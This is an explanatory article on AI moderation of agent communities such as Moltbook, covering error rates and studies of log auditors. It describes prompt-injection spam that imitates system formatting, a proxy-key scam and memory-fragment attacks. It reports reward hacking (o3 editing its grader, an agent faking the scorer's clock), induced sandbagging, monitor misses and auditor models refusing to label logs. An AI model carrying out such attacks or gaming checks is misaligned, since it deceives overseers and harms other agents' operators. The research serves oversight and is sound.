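# Can AI systems police communities made up of other AI systems?

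## What would policing a community of AI agents involve?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, following instructions from an operator, the person or organisation that set it up. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it can use its tools to open websites, edit files, run commands on a computer and send messages without a person approving each step. An agent community is a shared space where many agents read and respond to one another, such as a public forum or a work channel inside one company. These spaces can produce more text than people can read, so the owner may use an AI moderator to keep order. The moderator is a model that judges what the agents write or do, and can trigger a penalty or refer the case to a person.

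### Moltbook, a forum for agents

The best-known agent community is Moltbook, a site resembling the discussion site Reddit that the American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on January 28, 2026. Agents post on topic boards called submolts, comment in threads, vote posts up or down and collect points called karma, while people are only supposed to watch. Platformer's newsletter column *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that Schlicht bought a new computer, installed the free agent software OpenClaw on it and named his agent Clawd Clawderberg, after the head of Meta. *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the agent then built the site to his instructions.

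*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent takes part in Moltbook. OpenClaw runs continuously on the operator's machine, and a scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals to work through a checklist. When an operator adds Moltbook, the site's installation file instructs the agent to add a checklist item for fetching a page of instructions from Moltbook's server and following it. The programmer Simon Willison recorded an interval of four hours or more in the launch week, and on February 5 the site cut it to 30 minutes. A participating agent therefore downloads instructions from somebody else's server twice an hour and follows them, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

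The number of agents on Moltbook depends on what one counts. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person, in a database that the site had left open to anyone. Far fewer agents appear in the site's activity. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, a study of Moltbook's first two months, found 175,036 distinct agents by March 29. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia and colleagues, 2026) counts about 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

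It is also unclear how much of this the agents produced unprompted. In *Best Of Moltbook*, a tour of the site on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the blogger supposes that operators' involvement varies widely, from telling an agent to post whatever it likes to dictating the text. The blogger also notes that comments arrived too fast for people to have written them all.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to estimate how many Moltbook accounts posted autonomously and how many were prompted by people. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person who prompts it at odd moments should disrupt that pattern. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of each account's gaps between posts by their mean. Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5, which Li interprets as leaning autonomous, and 36.8% scored above 1, which Li interprets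 as human prompting. The rest were unclear. A 44-hour outage gave the method some support. Every operator had to reconnect by hand afterward, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours belonged to the irregular group.

The lower figure is probably too low, though. Suppose an agent wakes on a perfect schedule and posts each time with probability *p*. Its score is then √(1 − *p*), which falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of its wakings. An agent that posts on one waking in ten scores 0.95 and is classed as unclear, even though no human is involved. The opposite error is also possible, since a person's spam script on a timer would look autonomous. The distinction may matter less to moderators than to people looking for machine consciousness. In *When Agents Talk*, the research company 10a Labs (2026) argues that an attack posted through an agent's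 account is just as dangerous whether a person or a model wrote it.

Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on March 10, 2026, and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that Meta hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr and did not disclose the price. Within days the site had new terms of service that make users fully responsible, at least on paper, for what their agents do, as the Korean outlet Digital Today reported, citing Business Insider.

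### Who keeps order on Moltbook

Schlicht "largely handed the reins" to his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, according to The Week's *Moltbook*, which cites NBC News. The radio station WBUR (2026) describes the agent as the site's administrator, whose tasks include introducing new users to the site and its policies. One of the first caretakers of a large agent forum was therefore an agent running on the same software as most of the members.

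Other controls are in the site's servers and instruction files. Zerhoudi and colleagues reconstructed the history of these controls from 41 archived copies of the files. On January 31 the site limited each agent to 100 comments a day, with a 20-second pause between them. From February 8 an agent could make at most three posts, write 20 comments and found one community in its first 24 hours. On February 14 the site added a rule against promoting cryptocurrency on the main board. The researchers call this rule a content filter, but the line they quote only tells agents not to post such material.

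Also in February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a puzzle before posting. The puzzle is meant to screen out people instead of bots, so it uses garbled arithmetic that a language model reads easily and a person reads slowly. 10a Labs notes that a person can still get past it by giving the puzzle to a language model. In the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, 10.0% of posts and 1.1% of comments are flagged as spam, yet leaked passwords and discussion of attacks stayed up.

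### One post, five steps

Moderation, whether of people or of agents, has five steps: observe, judge, penalise, hear appeals and escalate. A real post from the 10a Labs collection illustrates what each step requires. Its title offered all AI agents the use of Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, as a gift, and its body gave a web address and an access key. An agent that adopted these settings would send all its requests to the model through a stranger's server, and whoever ran that server could read every prompt and alter every answer. A moderator might handle the post as follows.

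To observe, the moderator collects the post and the context needed to interpret it: the account's age and other posts, copies of the same text elsewhere, and the replies. The platform can see all of this, but it cannot see whether any agent that read the post then changed its own settings, because that happens on the agent's own machine.

Then the moderator has to judge the post against a rule. 10a Labs had a language model do this for 228,684 posts. The model first separated harmless posts from the rest, then sorted the rest into toxic (open hostility), manipulative (covert pressure) and malicious (scams, theft of passwords, harmful commands). A post that fitted several labels got the most severe one. The free offer contains no insult or threat, so a check on tone would let it through. It is malicious because of where the address leads, and a moderator that knows nothing about the address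 has to infer this from how odd the offer is.

If the verdict is guilty, the platform can delete the post, slow the account down, ban the agent, or ban every agent with the same owner. Deleting the post protects agents that have not yet read it, but it does not help those that have already switched to the stranger's server. The platform does not know which agents have switched.

The operator may object, perhaps because the address belongs to an honest reseller and the moderator misread a clumsy advertisement. On large platforms for people, another AI system often hears the appeal. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's AI moderation has been deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users can often appeal only to more AI. A second model with the same information and tendencies may well repeat the first one's mistake.

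Escalation means passing a case from the AI moderator to a human who decides. It can follow an appeal or come straight after a doubtful judgment. For the free offer, a security specialist could settle the case by testing the address on an isolated computer. At 10a Labs, a specialist reviewed the 3,378 posts that its model had labelled malicious, roughly 200 for each of the seventeen days of posting. If the specialist had also reviewed the toxic and manipulative posts, the load would have been about 2,500 a day. A platform's threshold for escalation largely determines how many people it must employ.

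### How to score a moderator

A moderator can err by missing a harmful post or by flagging a harmless one. A single "accuracy" figure doesn't distinguish between these errors, so researchers use several measures instead. The examples in the table use an imaginary moderator and 10,000 posts, and assume that 1.48% of the posts are malicious, the share that 10a Labs found on Moltbook. The moderator catches 133 of the 148 malicious posts and wrongly flags 493 of the 9,852 others.

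| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all items that are harmful before anyone checks | 148 of 10,000, or 1.48% |
| Recall | Share of harmful items that the moderator catches | 133 of 148, or 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless items that the moderator wrongly flags | 493 of 9,852, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are in fact harmful | 133 of 626, or 21% |
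| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1 | 2 × 0.21 × 0.90 / (0.21 + 0.90), or 0.34 |

This moderator catches 90% of malicious posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Because harmless posts are so much more common, nearly four in five of its flags are false.

The base rate in turn depends on what the rules forbid. When 10a Labs also counted toxic and manipulative posts, the rate was 18.28%. At that rate, a moderator with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 80%. The larger figure is less reliable, though, because most of the posts it counts were labelled manipulative, the label on which the company's human reviewers most often disagreed with the model.

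### What is different about agents

Astral Codex Ten observes that most Moltbook agents are the same AI underneath. Firm numbers are scarce because only 1.5% of agents name their model in their profile, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 89% of those name Anthropic's Claude. People vary, so a scam that fools one person will fail on most of their neighbours, and some of them will complain. Copies of one model have different instructions and memories but share their training, so a text that fools one has a good chance of fooling thousands, possibly including the moderator, which may be another copy.

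Bans are less effective when accounts are easy to create. When Wiz reviewed Moltbook, it found that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop because the site set no limit. According to 10a Labs, a single account published 4,999 posts within one minute on January 31. A person banned from a forum loses a name and perhaps years of acquaintance there, but an operator with 88 agents loses only one of them and can make another. Moltbook does ask a human to vouch for each agent by email and with a post on X, which makes registration somewhat harder, but X accounts are easy to create too. In Li's data, between 18% and 29% of agents, depending on how regularly they posted, belonged to X accounts with no followers.

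It can also be hard to tell why an agent posted something hostile. The post may come from its operator's orders, a habit of the model, or something the agent read an hour earlier. People's motives are hard to establish too, but written records would often do much to explain an agent's. Its character, posting rules and memory are stored in text files that its operator writes or keeps, and the platform does not see them.

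The platform writes part of its members' instructions and can change that part for all of them within half an hour, which no forum for people has ever been able to do. Anyone who broke into the server that holds the instruction file could do the same. This is a serious worry because Wiz found that outsiders could edit any post on the site.

Moderators of an agent community have little time to act. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median wait for a first comment on Moltbook is 55 seconds. If 10,000 agents each wake every 30 minutes to visit a site, it gets five or six visits a second. If a human reviewer takes an hour to reach a bad post, each of those agents will have had two chances to read it.

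AI agents can be attacked through what they read. Prompt injection is text written so that a model treats it as an instruction. Posts in one spam campaign on Moltbook opened with a cheerful greeting to the forum, then imitated the hidden formatting that marks commands from an agent's own system and ordered agents to upvote and follow certain accounts. A person would see gibberish after the greeting. 10a Labs counted 1,884 such posts, though it did not measure how many agents obeyed. Platformer says that no mainstream social network had previously given attackers an open channel for spreading malicious software to its users' devices.

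Agents are harder to police when they have memory. Platformer also cites a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that an attacker can split an instruction into fragments that each look innocent, let an agent store them, and have them combine later. No single post then breaks a rule, so a moderator that judges posts one at a time finds nothing to remove. If the moderator is a language model, the author of any post it checks can also try to give it orders.

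## Do AI agents keep order among themselves?

On a forum for people, moderators do only part of the policing. Members also argue with bad posts, vote them down and stop talking to whoever writes them. If agents did the same, an AI moderator would have much less to do. Agents on Moltbook sometimes object to each other's posts, but the agent they object to almost never returns to the thread, and researchers have found no clear change in what it posts afterwards.

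### Objections on Moltbook

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied whether agents challenge risky instructions. Their archive held 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They labeled a post action-inducing if it contained at least one keyword that tells a reader to act, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. They sorted the comments with a second keyword list, counting "good idea" as endorsement, "unsafe" or "don't do this" as norm enforcement, and insults as toxicity. Most comments matched nothing and were labeled neutral. Norm-enforcing replies made up a larger share of the comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts. Toxic replies were rare on both.

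Manik and Wang (2026) measured the strength of this link in a follow-up on the same archive, *Emergent decentralized regulation in a purely synthetic society*. When a post's directive language rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a corrective reply rose by a factor of 1.136 (95% interval 1.043 to 1.237). This is a small effect. If 10% of replies to an average post were corrective, about 11.2% of replies to a post one standard deviation more directive would be.

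Some of the effect may be agreement rather than correction. Suppose a post tells agents never to run unknown software, and a reply agrees that such software is risky. The keyword lists would count this exchange as norm enforcement because the post contains directive language and the reply contains a warning word.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a clearer violation in *MoltNet*. In February, agents flooded Moltbook with posts for mbc-20, a token-trading scheme in which each post carries a short line of code that creates or moves tokens. They published 356,389 of these posts on February 9, 96% of the day's total. The flood reached 47 of the 160 communities the researchers examined, all of which had at least 100 posts and no stated interest in such trading. The researchers also found 886 distinct posts that discussed the flood in ordinary language. They labelled 305 of these as complaints,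 including one in which an agent called every other post spam and saw "zero actual conversations".

Of the 30 invaded communities that discussed the flood, 21 had at least one complaint. So did 30 of the 60 communities that discussed it without having been hit, and Feng and colleagues interpret those complaints as enforcement across community borders. No agent mentioned the flood in another 17 invaded communities, and counting those, 21 of 47 had complaints, or 45%. The complaints were few compared with the roughly 597,000 mbc-20 posts in the whole data set, though the comparison is rough because the researchers looked for complaints in only some communities. The complaints were separate posts to the whole community, so an agent minting tokens had no particular reason to open them.

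It's also unclear whether these objections reflect a shared norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on norms among language-model agents, distinguishes what agents do from what they expect others to do and to approve of. Its experimental design includes asking each agent privately about those expectations in every round. The Moltbook studies have no such measure. Many agents there seem to run on the same model, and if that model tends to be cautious about commands from strangers, thousands of agents could object to the same post without learning anything from each other.

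### What follows an objection

Downvoting is the easiest way for an agent to object, since it doesn't require writing anything. Yet Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found only 1,084 downvotes on comments, about one for every 6,200 comments. Posts received 19,340 downvotes and 3.2 million upvotes, so downvotes were about 0.6% of the votes on posts. The researchers estimate that downvotes typically make up 10–20% of all votes on Reddit.

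Voters didn't single out the worst accounts for downvotes either, and if anything treated them more favorably than other accounts. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 368 upvotes for every downvote, compared with about 196 across the whole site.

A written objection might still work if the accused agent read it and answered. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on similar subjects. They used Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021 to exclude text written by language models. On both sites they searched for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong" to find replies that challenged an earlier comment, then checked whether the challenged author appeared again later in the exchange. The author returned in 40.9% of cases on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook.

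A challenge passed a stricter test only if the author returned, the exchange continued, and the author offered a real clarification, concession or defence. On Reddit, 34.4% of challenges passed, compared with 4 of 1,005 (0.4%) on Moltbook.

This method only covers challenges to comments. Most comments on Moltbook reply directly to a post, so the method misses most objections to posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues partly fill this gap by finding that 91.4% of post authors never comment in their own threads.

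Zhang and colleagues found that Moltbook authors hardly ever return after friendly replies either, so their silence after a challenge doesn't mean that they are defying their critics. Even on Reddit, a challenge raised the author's rate of return by only 6.1 percentage points compared with other replies at a similar depth in the same thread. People mostly come back because they are having a conversation, and Moltbook has few conversations. In the five communities, only 6.4% of comments reply to another comment, compared with 66.3% on Reddit.

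Many of the accused agents may no longer be running. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped posting or commenting more than two days before data collection ended. Those that stay seldom meet the same agent twice, so a bad reputation matters less. Only 3.3% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had already reported little two-way exchange in a snapshot taken about five days after launch.

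An agent could also read a corrective reply and improve without answering it. Manik and Wang tested this in their follow-up by comparing an agent's next 5, 10 or 20 contributions after a corrective reply with everything else that agent wrote. The later contributions were slightly less directive, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

Another of their tests measured whether comments became less directive after a thread's first corrective reply. Across all the threads the researchers could use, the median change was near zero. In 32 threads, the comments did become less directive in the 12 hours after the reply, but the researchers had picked threads that already contained directive comments. Such threads usually become less directive later, whether or not the correction has any effect.

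Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached a similar conclusion from the content of agents' posts. They found that agents ignored community feedback and didn't adapt to the agents they interacted with. Each agent's posts seemed to follow from its model or its first instructions.

Feng and colleagues report the opposite for praise. In their data, popular agents wrote more than half of their posts after their most upvoted one, and 71% of 9,214 agents moved further from their profile descriptions after that post. I'm not convinced the upvotes caused this.

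If an agent's luckiest post comes early, most of its posts will come after it. The researchers also found that agents drift from their profiles over time regardless, and they had no comparison group to separate the two effects.

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Manik and Wang's first paper and *MoltNet* count the objections that agents voiced. Zerhoudi et al. and Zhang et al. count votes and return visits, which show whether those objections had any effect. Agents that comment on whatever they see and then move on would produce both results.

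### How reliable the labels are

In much of *MoltNet*, GPT-5.1-nano, a small language model from OpenAI, decided which texts were complaints, challenges or corrections. Feng and colleagues checked its work on a different task, recognising when a community's posts follow a fixed template. The mbc-20 code identified with certainty which posts belonged to the scheme, and the model's labels matched it almost perfectly. But a fixed template is much easier to recognise than mild dissatisfaction, and the paper reports no such check for the complaint labels.

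This matters because a community is counted as complaining if it has even one complaint. The 90 communities that discussed the flood had about ten relevant posts each. If 5% of neutral posts were wrongly labeled as complaints, a community with ten neutral posts would have a 40% chance of at least one false complaint. The strongest complaints are hard to misread, so some agents certainly objected, but the figure of 21 communities in 30 could be far off.

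Zhang and colleagues tested their labels more thoroughly and found a serious weakness. When GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, reviewed a sample of the challenges that the keyword search had found, it confirmed 66% of those from Reddit and only 22% of those from Moltbook. In one of the paper's examples, an agent praises the idea that values can't be compressed, and the supposed challenger replies that developers should "stop trying to compress values into clean rules". The reply reads more like agreement, but it contains "stop" and "rule", which are on the keyword list.

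If most of the Moltbook challenges weren't genuine, their authors had less reason to return. The researchers therefore divided the share of challenges that drew any reply by the share that were genuine. This raised Moltbook's figure from 1.8% to 8.4% and Reddit's from 58.8% to 89.2%. Reddit's adjusted figure is still more than ten times Moltbook's.

They also had two models judge whether a challenge led to a substantive answer:

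| Judge | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 1.5% |

The two models' figures for Reddit differ by a factor of two, so neither is a reliable estimate of how often people repair their mistakes. Their labels match in 99.1% of the Moltbook cases, but usually nobody had replied, so there was nothing to judge. A human annotator found substantive answers in 4 of 55 Moltbook cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 17%. A second annotator misunderstood the task, so the researchers dropped that annotator's labels.

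The return rate is also inconsistent for Moltbook challenges found with a stricter keyword list. The original author returned in 1.5% of them by the paper's full count, but in eight of the 100 examined more closely. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, though even 8% would be only a fifth of Reddit's.

The labels in *Form Without Function* need similar caution. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 0.01% of the links between messages as conflicts, but their classifier was trained on human debates and may miss the way agents disagree. To find harmful content, they labeled 2.5 million posts and comments by how close in meaning they were to 44,376 posts that already had labels, and 7.2% came out as malicious. The 10a Labs figure for posts was 1.48%. The two data sets differ, but a nearly fivefold gap is a reason not to rely on either figure.

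The low downvote count and the absence of post authors come straight from the site's records, so they don't have this problem. The evidence that objections have little effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that agents enforce norms.

### Whether agents answer criticism they can see

Agents might fail to respond because they can't, or because the criticism never reaches them. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment on four language models. They wrote five claims and a challenge to each, gave the models ten different personalities, and generated 48,000 replies. They varied whether the model could read the challenge and whether it received a notification.

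GPT-5.4 used phrases of repair, such as "fair point" or "to clarify", in 40.9% of replies when it could read the challenge and in 7.8% when it could not. With a friendly comment of the same length, the rate was 7.3%, so the increase came from the disagreement rather than the extra text. A notification alone raised GPT-5.4's rate by only about 4 percentage points. Seeing the challenge also raised the rate in the other three models, by 7 to 42 points.

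This experiment measured only what models wrote in five invented arguments, and a model that writes "sorry" may carry on as before. Still, it suggests that much of the silence on Moltbook comes from how the site and its agents are set up. Until about March 1, the checklist that agents followed on each visit had no step for reading replies to their own posts.

### Hard limits and soft guidance

The site's instruction files were another way to influence agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to these files, usually over seven days on each side.

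| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| February 5 | Visits every 30 minutes | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| February 8 | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| February 14 | Written rule against promoting cryptocurrency on the main board | Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
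| February 25 | Puzzle before posting, and looser rules on following others | Daily posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629, and the spam share from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About March 1 | New checklist | Daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 |

The researchers conclude that hard constraints change behaviour at once, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes a step in their checklist. For weeks, guidance to upvote helpful posts, correct wrong ones and welcome newcomers had been in a reference file outside the checklist, and few agents followed it.

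The limits on new agents are the best evidence for hard constraints, but they probably didn't cause the whole fall. The mbc-20 flood peaked the day after they took effect, and the number of new agents in the comparison nearly tripled. Newcomers averaged about 29 first-day actions besides posts before the change and 0.4 after it, far below the 20 comments the new rule allowed. Many of them may have been token-minting scripts that weren't designed to comment. Newcomers also averaged 3.57 first-day posts under a limit of three, so either some got past the limit or the researchers measured the first day differently from the site.

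The cryptocurrency rule looks weaker still. Crypto posts on the main board fell by 83%, but their share of the board fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that other posts fell by about 79% in the same period, so the rule may have done little. The share later dropped to 15.1%, then jumped to 53.1% after the February 25 changes. The rule was also a written request, which makes it a doubtful example of a hard constraint.

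The puzzle's effect is harder to assess. The share of posts still awaiting verification rose from 28.7% to 66.8% after the puzzle was introduced. Posts were supposed to stay hidden until their authors solved the puzzle, so readers may have seen less spam even as agents submitted more of it.

The March checklist is the most direct test of whether turning advice into a step changes what agents do. One instruction was "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. Another was to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote only rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. Replying to activity on their own posts became the top priority, yet post authors took part in 12.7% of threads afterwards, compared with 13.1% before. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, so the habit may have needed longer to appear. For now, there is good evidence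 that checklists reduce posting and weak evidence that they increase upvoting, while their effect on answering critics is unproven.

### What complaints are still good for

A complaint can't persuade the accused agent to stop if that agent never reads it, but it may still protect other agents. First comments on Moltbook often come so quickly that a warning under a malicious post could appear before most readers arrive. Manik and Wang could not see which instructions agents had carried out, so it is unknown whether those readers would heed the warning.

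A moderator could also use complaints to decide where to look. This could help with a new kind of scam that no filter detects yet. It would have added little during the mbc-20 flood, when searching for the code would have found every offending post. The moderator would have to check each complaint before acting on it, since an attacker with many accounts can file false ones.

The platform could also show an agent the text of any complaint about it. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this would get more answers than a notification alone, and an agent that had made an honest mistake might correct it. Showing the complaint would not stop a script that posts tokens on a timer or an agent whose operator has told it to run a scam, so the platform has to block those posts itself.

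## How often do AI moderators get it wrong?

Researchers have tested how well language models recognise misconduct in individual posts and in the logs that agents produce as they work. In the best results, models caught nearly all of one kind of misconduct while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless logs. But where misconduct is rare, that false positive rate produces more false flags than true ones.

### Errors on posts

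*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, compares general-purpose language models with guard models, which developers train specifically to separate safe text from unsafe. The general-purpose models wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average. All four guard models had lower false positive rates, but some missed many unsafe items. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 65.5% of them and Google's ShieldGemma only 49.8%. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

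If both models judged the same posts, the two recall figures also imply that they disagreed on at least 15.7% of the harmful ones, which Llama Guard 3 caught and ShieldGemma missed. The real disagreement is probably larger, because this minimum assumes that ShieldGemma also missed everything Llama Guard 3 missed.

Some errors seem to come from judging a text by its vocabulary. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, did not flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which is hostile but contains no slur. In another example from the benchmark, a model flagged a harmless remark someone made about themselves. OLMo-2-7B rarely flags harmless text, but a model can do that by flagging very little of anything.

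The errors also depend on the type of rule. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models had high recall when scored against the original labels of several data sets. It then tested moderation criteria separately. Under one criterion, most errors were false positives because the models overreacted to surface features of the text. Under two others, most models either missed unsafe cases or flagged too many, depending on the data set. A forum that enforces only some of a benchmark's rules therefore can't assume that the overall score applies to it.

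If a moderator's confidence reliably matched its accuracy, a platform could send only the doubtful cases to people. *Safety-Flag* measured this with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The gap was 0.205 for general-purpose models and 0.13 for guard models on material that they were not known to have trained on. With gaps this large, if a platform skipped human review whenever the moderator was at least 95% confident, far more than 5% of the unreviewed verdicts could be wrong.

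Results on real posts differ from results on benchmarks. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, a social network for people that uses both automated labels and human moderators. Human annotators judged 27 of the posts unsafe. Bluesky had labelled six of these and none of the 973 safe posts. Its automated system was responsible for ten of the unsafe posts and labelled six of them, a recall of 60%. Its human moderators were responsible for the rest and labelled none, probably because they mostly see posts that someone has reported.

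With only ten relevant posts, the true recall could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The absence of false positives among the 973 safe posts is firmer evidence, since a true rate above about 0.3% would probably have produced at least one. However, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that only 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were unsafe, so roughly one label in six was wrong. Many of the mistakes involve pictures, such as film stills, pop album covers and body art that resembles self-harm.

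Benchmarks contain many more borderline items than a random sample of posts does, so the gap between Bluesky's near-zero rate and the 32.9% in *Safety-Flag* doesn't mean that Bluesky's system is a hundred times better. In the second Bluesky study, 34.6% of a set of unlabelled posts that it calls "near-moderated" proved to be unsafe. A moderator's false positive rate and recall therefore depend on the posts it is tested on, and a platform has to measure both on its own material. None of these studies used posts by agents.

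### Errors on agents' logs

An agent's log records the commands it ran, their output and, for some models, the reasoning it wrote along the way. Logs can reveal misconduct that never appears in a post. They are very long, so the companies and institutes that examine them increasingly use a language model as the auditor.

The main public test of such auditors comes from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. Its MALT data set contains 10,919 logs of 21 models working on software and research tasks, and focuses on two kinds of misconduct, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means exploiting a task or its scoring in a way the designers didn't intend, for example by rewriting a test instead of solving the problem. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming.

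METR split each log into chunks, repeated the first five messages in every chunk for context, and asked a model to score the log from 0 to 10 for the misconduct in question. Any score above a chosen threshold counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more harmless logs, so auditors can only be compared fairly at the same false positive rate. METR used 5%, which produces about as many false alarms as its staff could check during an evaluation.

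In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, the political scientists Hall and Thompson (2026) reran this test with two of METR's original auditors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At the same 5% rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives more exact figures.

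| Test | Reward hacking caught | Sandbagging caught |
|---|---|---|
| METR, best monitors | 87% | 78% |
| Hall and Thompson, as reported by OpenTools | about 98% (GPT-5) | 71–81% |

The improvement on reward hacking is more likely to come from imprecise measurement than from better models, since GPT-5 was already METR's best monitor in 2025. MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so 11 percentage points correspond to about 11 logs. METR also found that its monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. This leaves few useful thresholds, and a handful of harmless logs with a score of 10 can noticeably change the recall at exactly 5%.

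In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system for solving a programming problem. It found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Its reasoning included an explanation of why the official scorer would then report 100%.

Auditors also miss equally obvious cases. METR describes an agent that had to make a piece of code run faster. The agent instead replaced the clock that the scoring program reads, so that a second of real time registered as a thousandth of a second. A comment in the agent's code described this as shrinking the scorer's notion of time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the log 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5, monitors also missed a few obvious cases that staff found by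 other means.

The sandbagging figure is harder to interpret because nearly all the examples are artificial. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging in its existing logs, including the most severe, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks. A second model then edited the reasoning to remove any mention of that instruction. The edited logs can be very explicit, and one contains the sentence "I want to sabotage this task", followed by a plan for a subtle mistake.

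Missing about a fifth of such cases is a poor result when the reasoning often reveals the plan. Recall fell further when METR hid the reasoning from the monitor. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might write nothing incriminating, and its log could look like that of a weaker model doing its best. METR suggests that investigators would have to compare the model's results across many tasks to notice the sandbagging.

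Both figures also come from an easier test than a platform would face. METR measured false positives mainly on logs with no misbehaviour, and excluded logs with some other label, such as those in which a model reasoned about whether it was in a test. A platform can't exclude these logs, and they are the harmless ones most likely to confuse an auditor.

Hall and Thompson also tried to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A platform could presumably have adjusted its prompt if it noticed the refusals. If its software treated a missing verdict as "no problem found", an auditor that refused every request would appear to have found no problems.

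### Why most flags can be false

If a moderator on Moltbook, where 10a Labs found 1.48% of posts malicious, wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts, most of its flags would be false. Suppose 1% of a forum's 100,000 posts are harmful. A moderator that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts raises 5,750 flags, 800 correct and 4,950 false, so its precision is about 14%. If the platform removed every flagged post, it would remove about six harmless posts for each harmful one.

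Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% has a large effect:

| False positive rate | Recall | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 800 | 495 | 62% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 500 | 495 | 50% |

The last row is there because a lower false positive rate usually comes with lower recall, as when a platform raises the threshold on the same moderator. The 50% is invented, but METR says that its monitors leave significant room for improvement where people can accept only very few false positives.

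In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Half the flags are correct when the false positive rate *f* equals *rb*/(1 − *b*), which is 0.81% in the example. Above that rate, a moderator's flags are wrong more often than right. If only one post in a thousand were harmful, the threshold would fall to 0.08%. Improving recall can't make up for a high false positive rate. Even with perfect recall, a 5% false positive rate would give a precision of only 17% in the example.

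OpenTools reports that Hall and Thompson's auditors would raise 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct flags, a precision of 40%. With a 5% false positive rate and 98% recall, that ratio implies that about 3.3% of logs contain misconduct. If only 1% did, the same auditor would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct flags.

One way to reduce false flags is to have a second model check everything the first moderator flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 640 of the 800 true flags and only about 248 of the 4,950 false ones, raising precision to 72%. Similar models may make the same mistakes, though, so the real gain could be much smaller.

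Developers can also train a model to raise fewer false alarms. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes an auditor trained to question other models and find a behaviour hidden in their instructions. When the auditor was rewarded for more concerning findings, it learned to make up alarming ones. Rewarding it for correctly detecting a planted behaviour also went wrong, because it learned to state conclusions it had not established.

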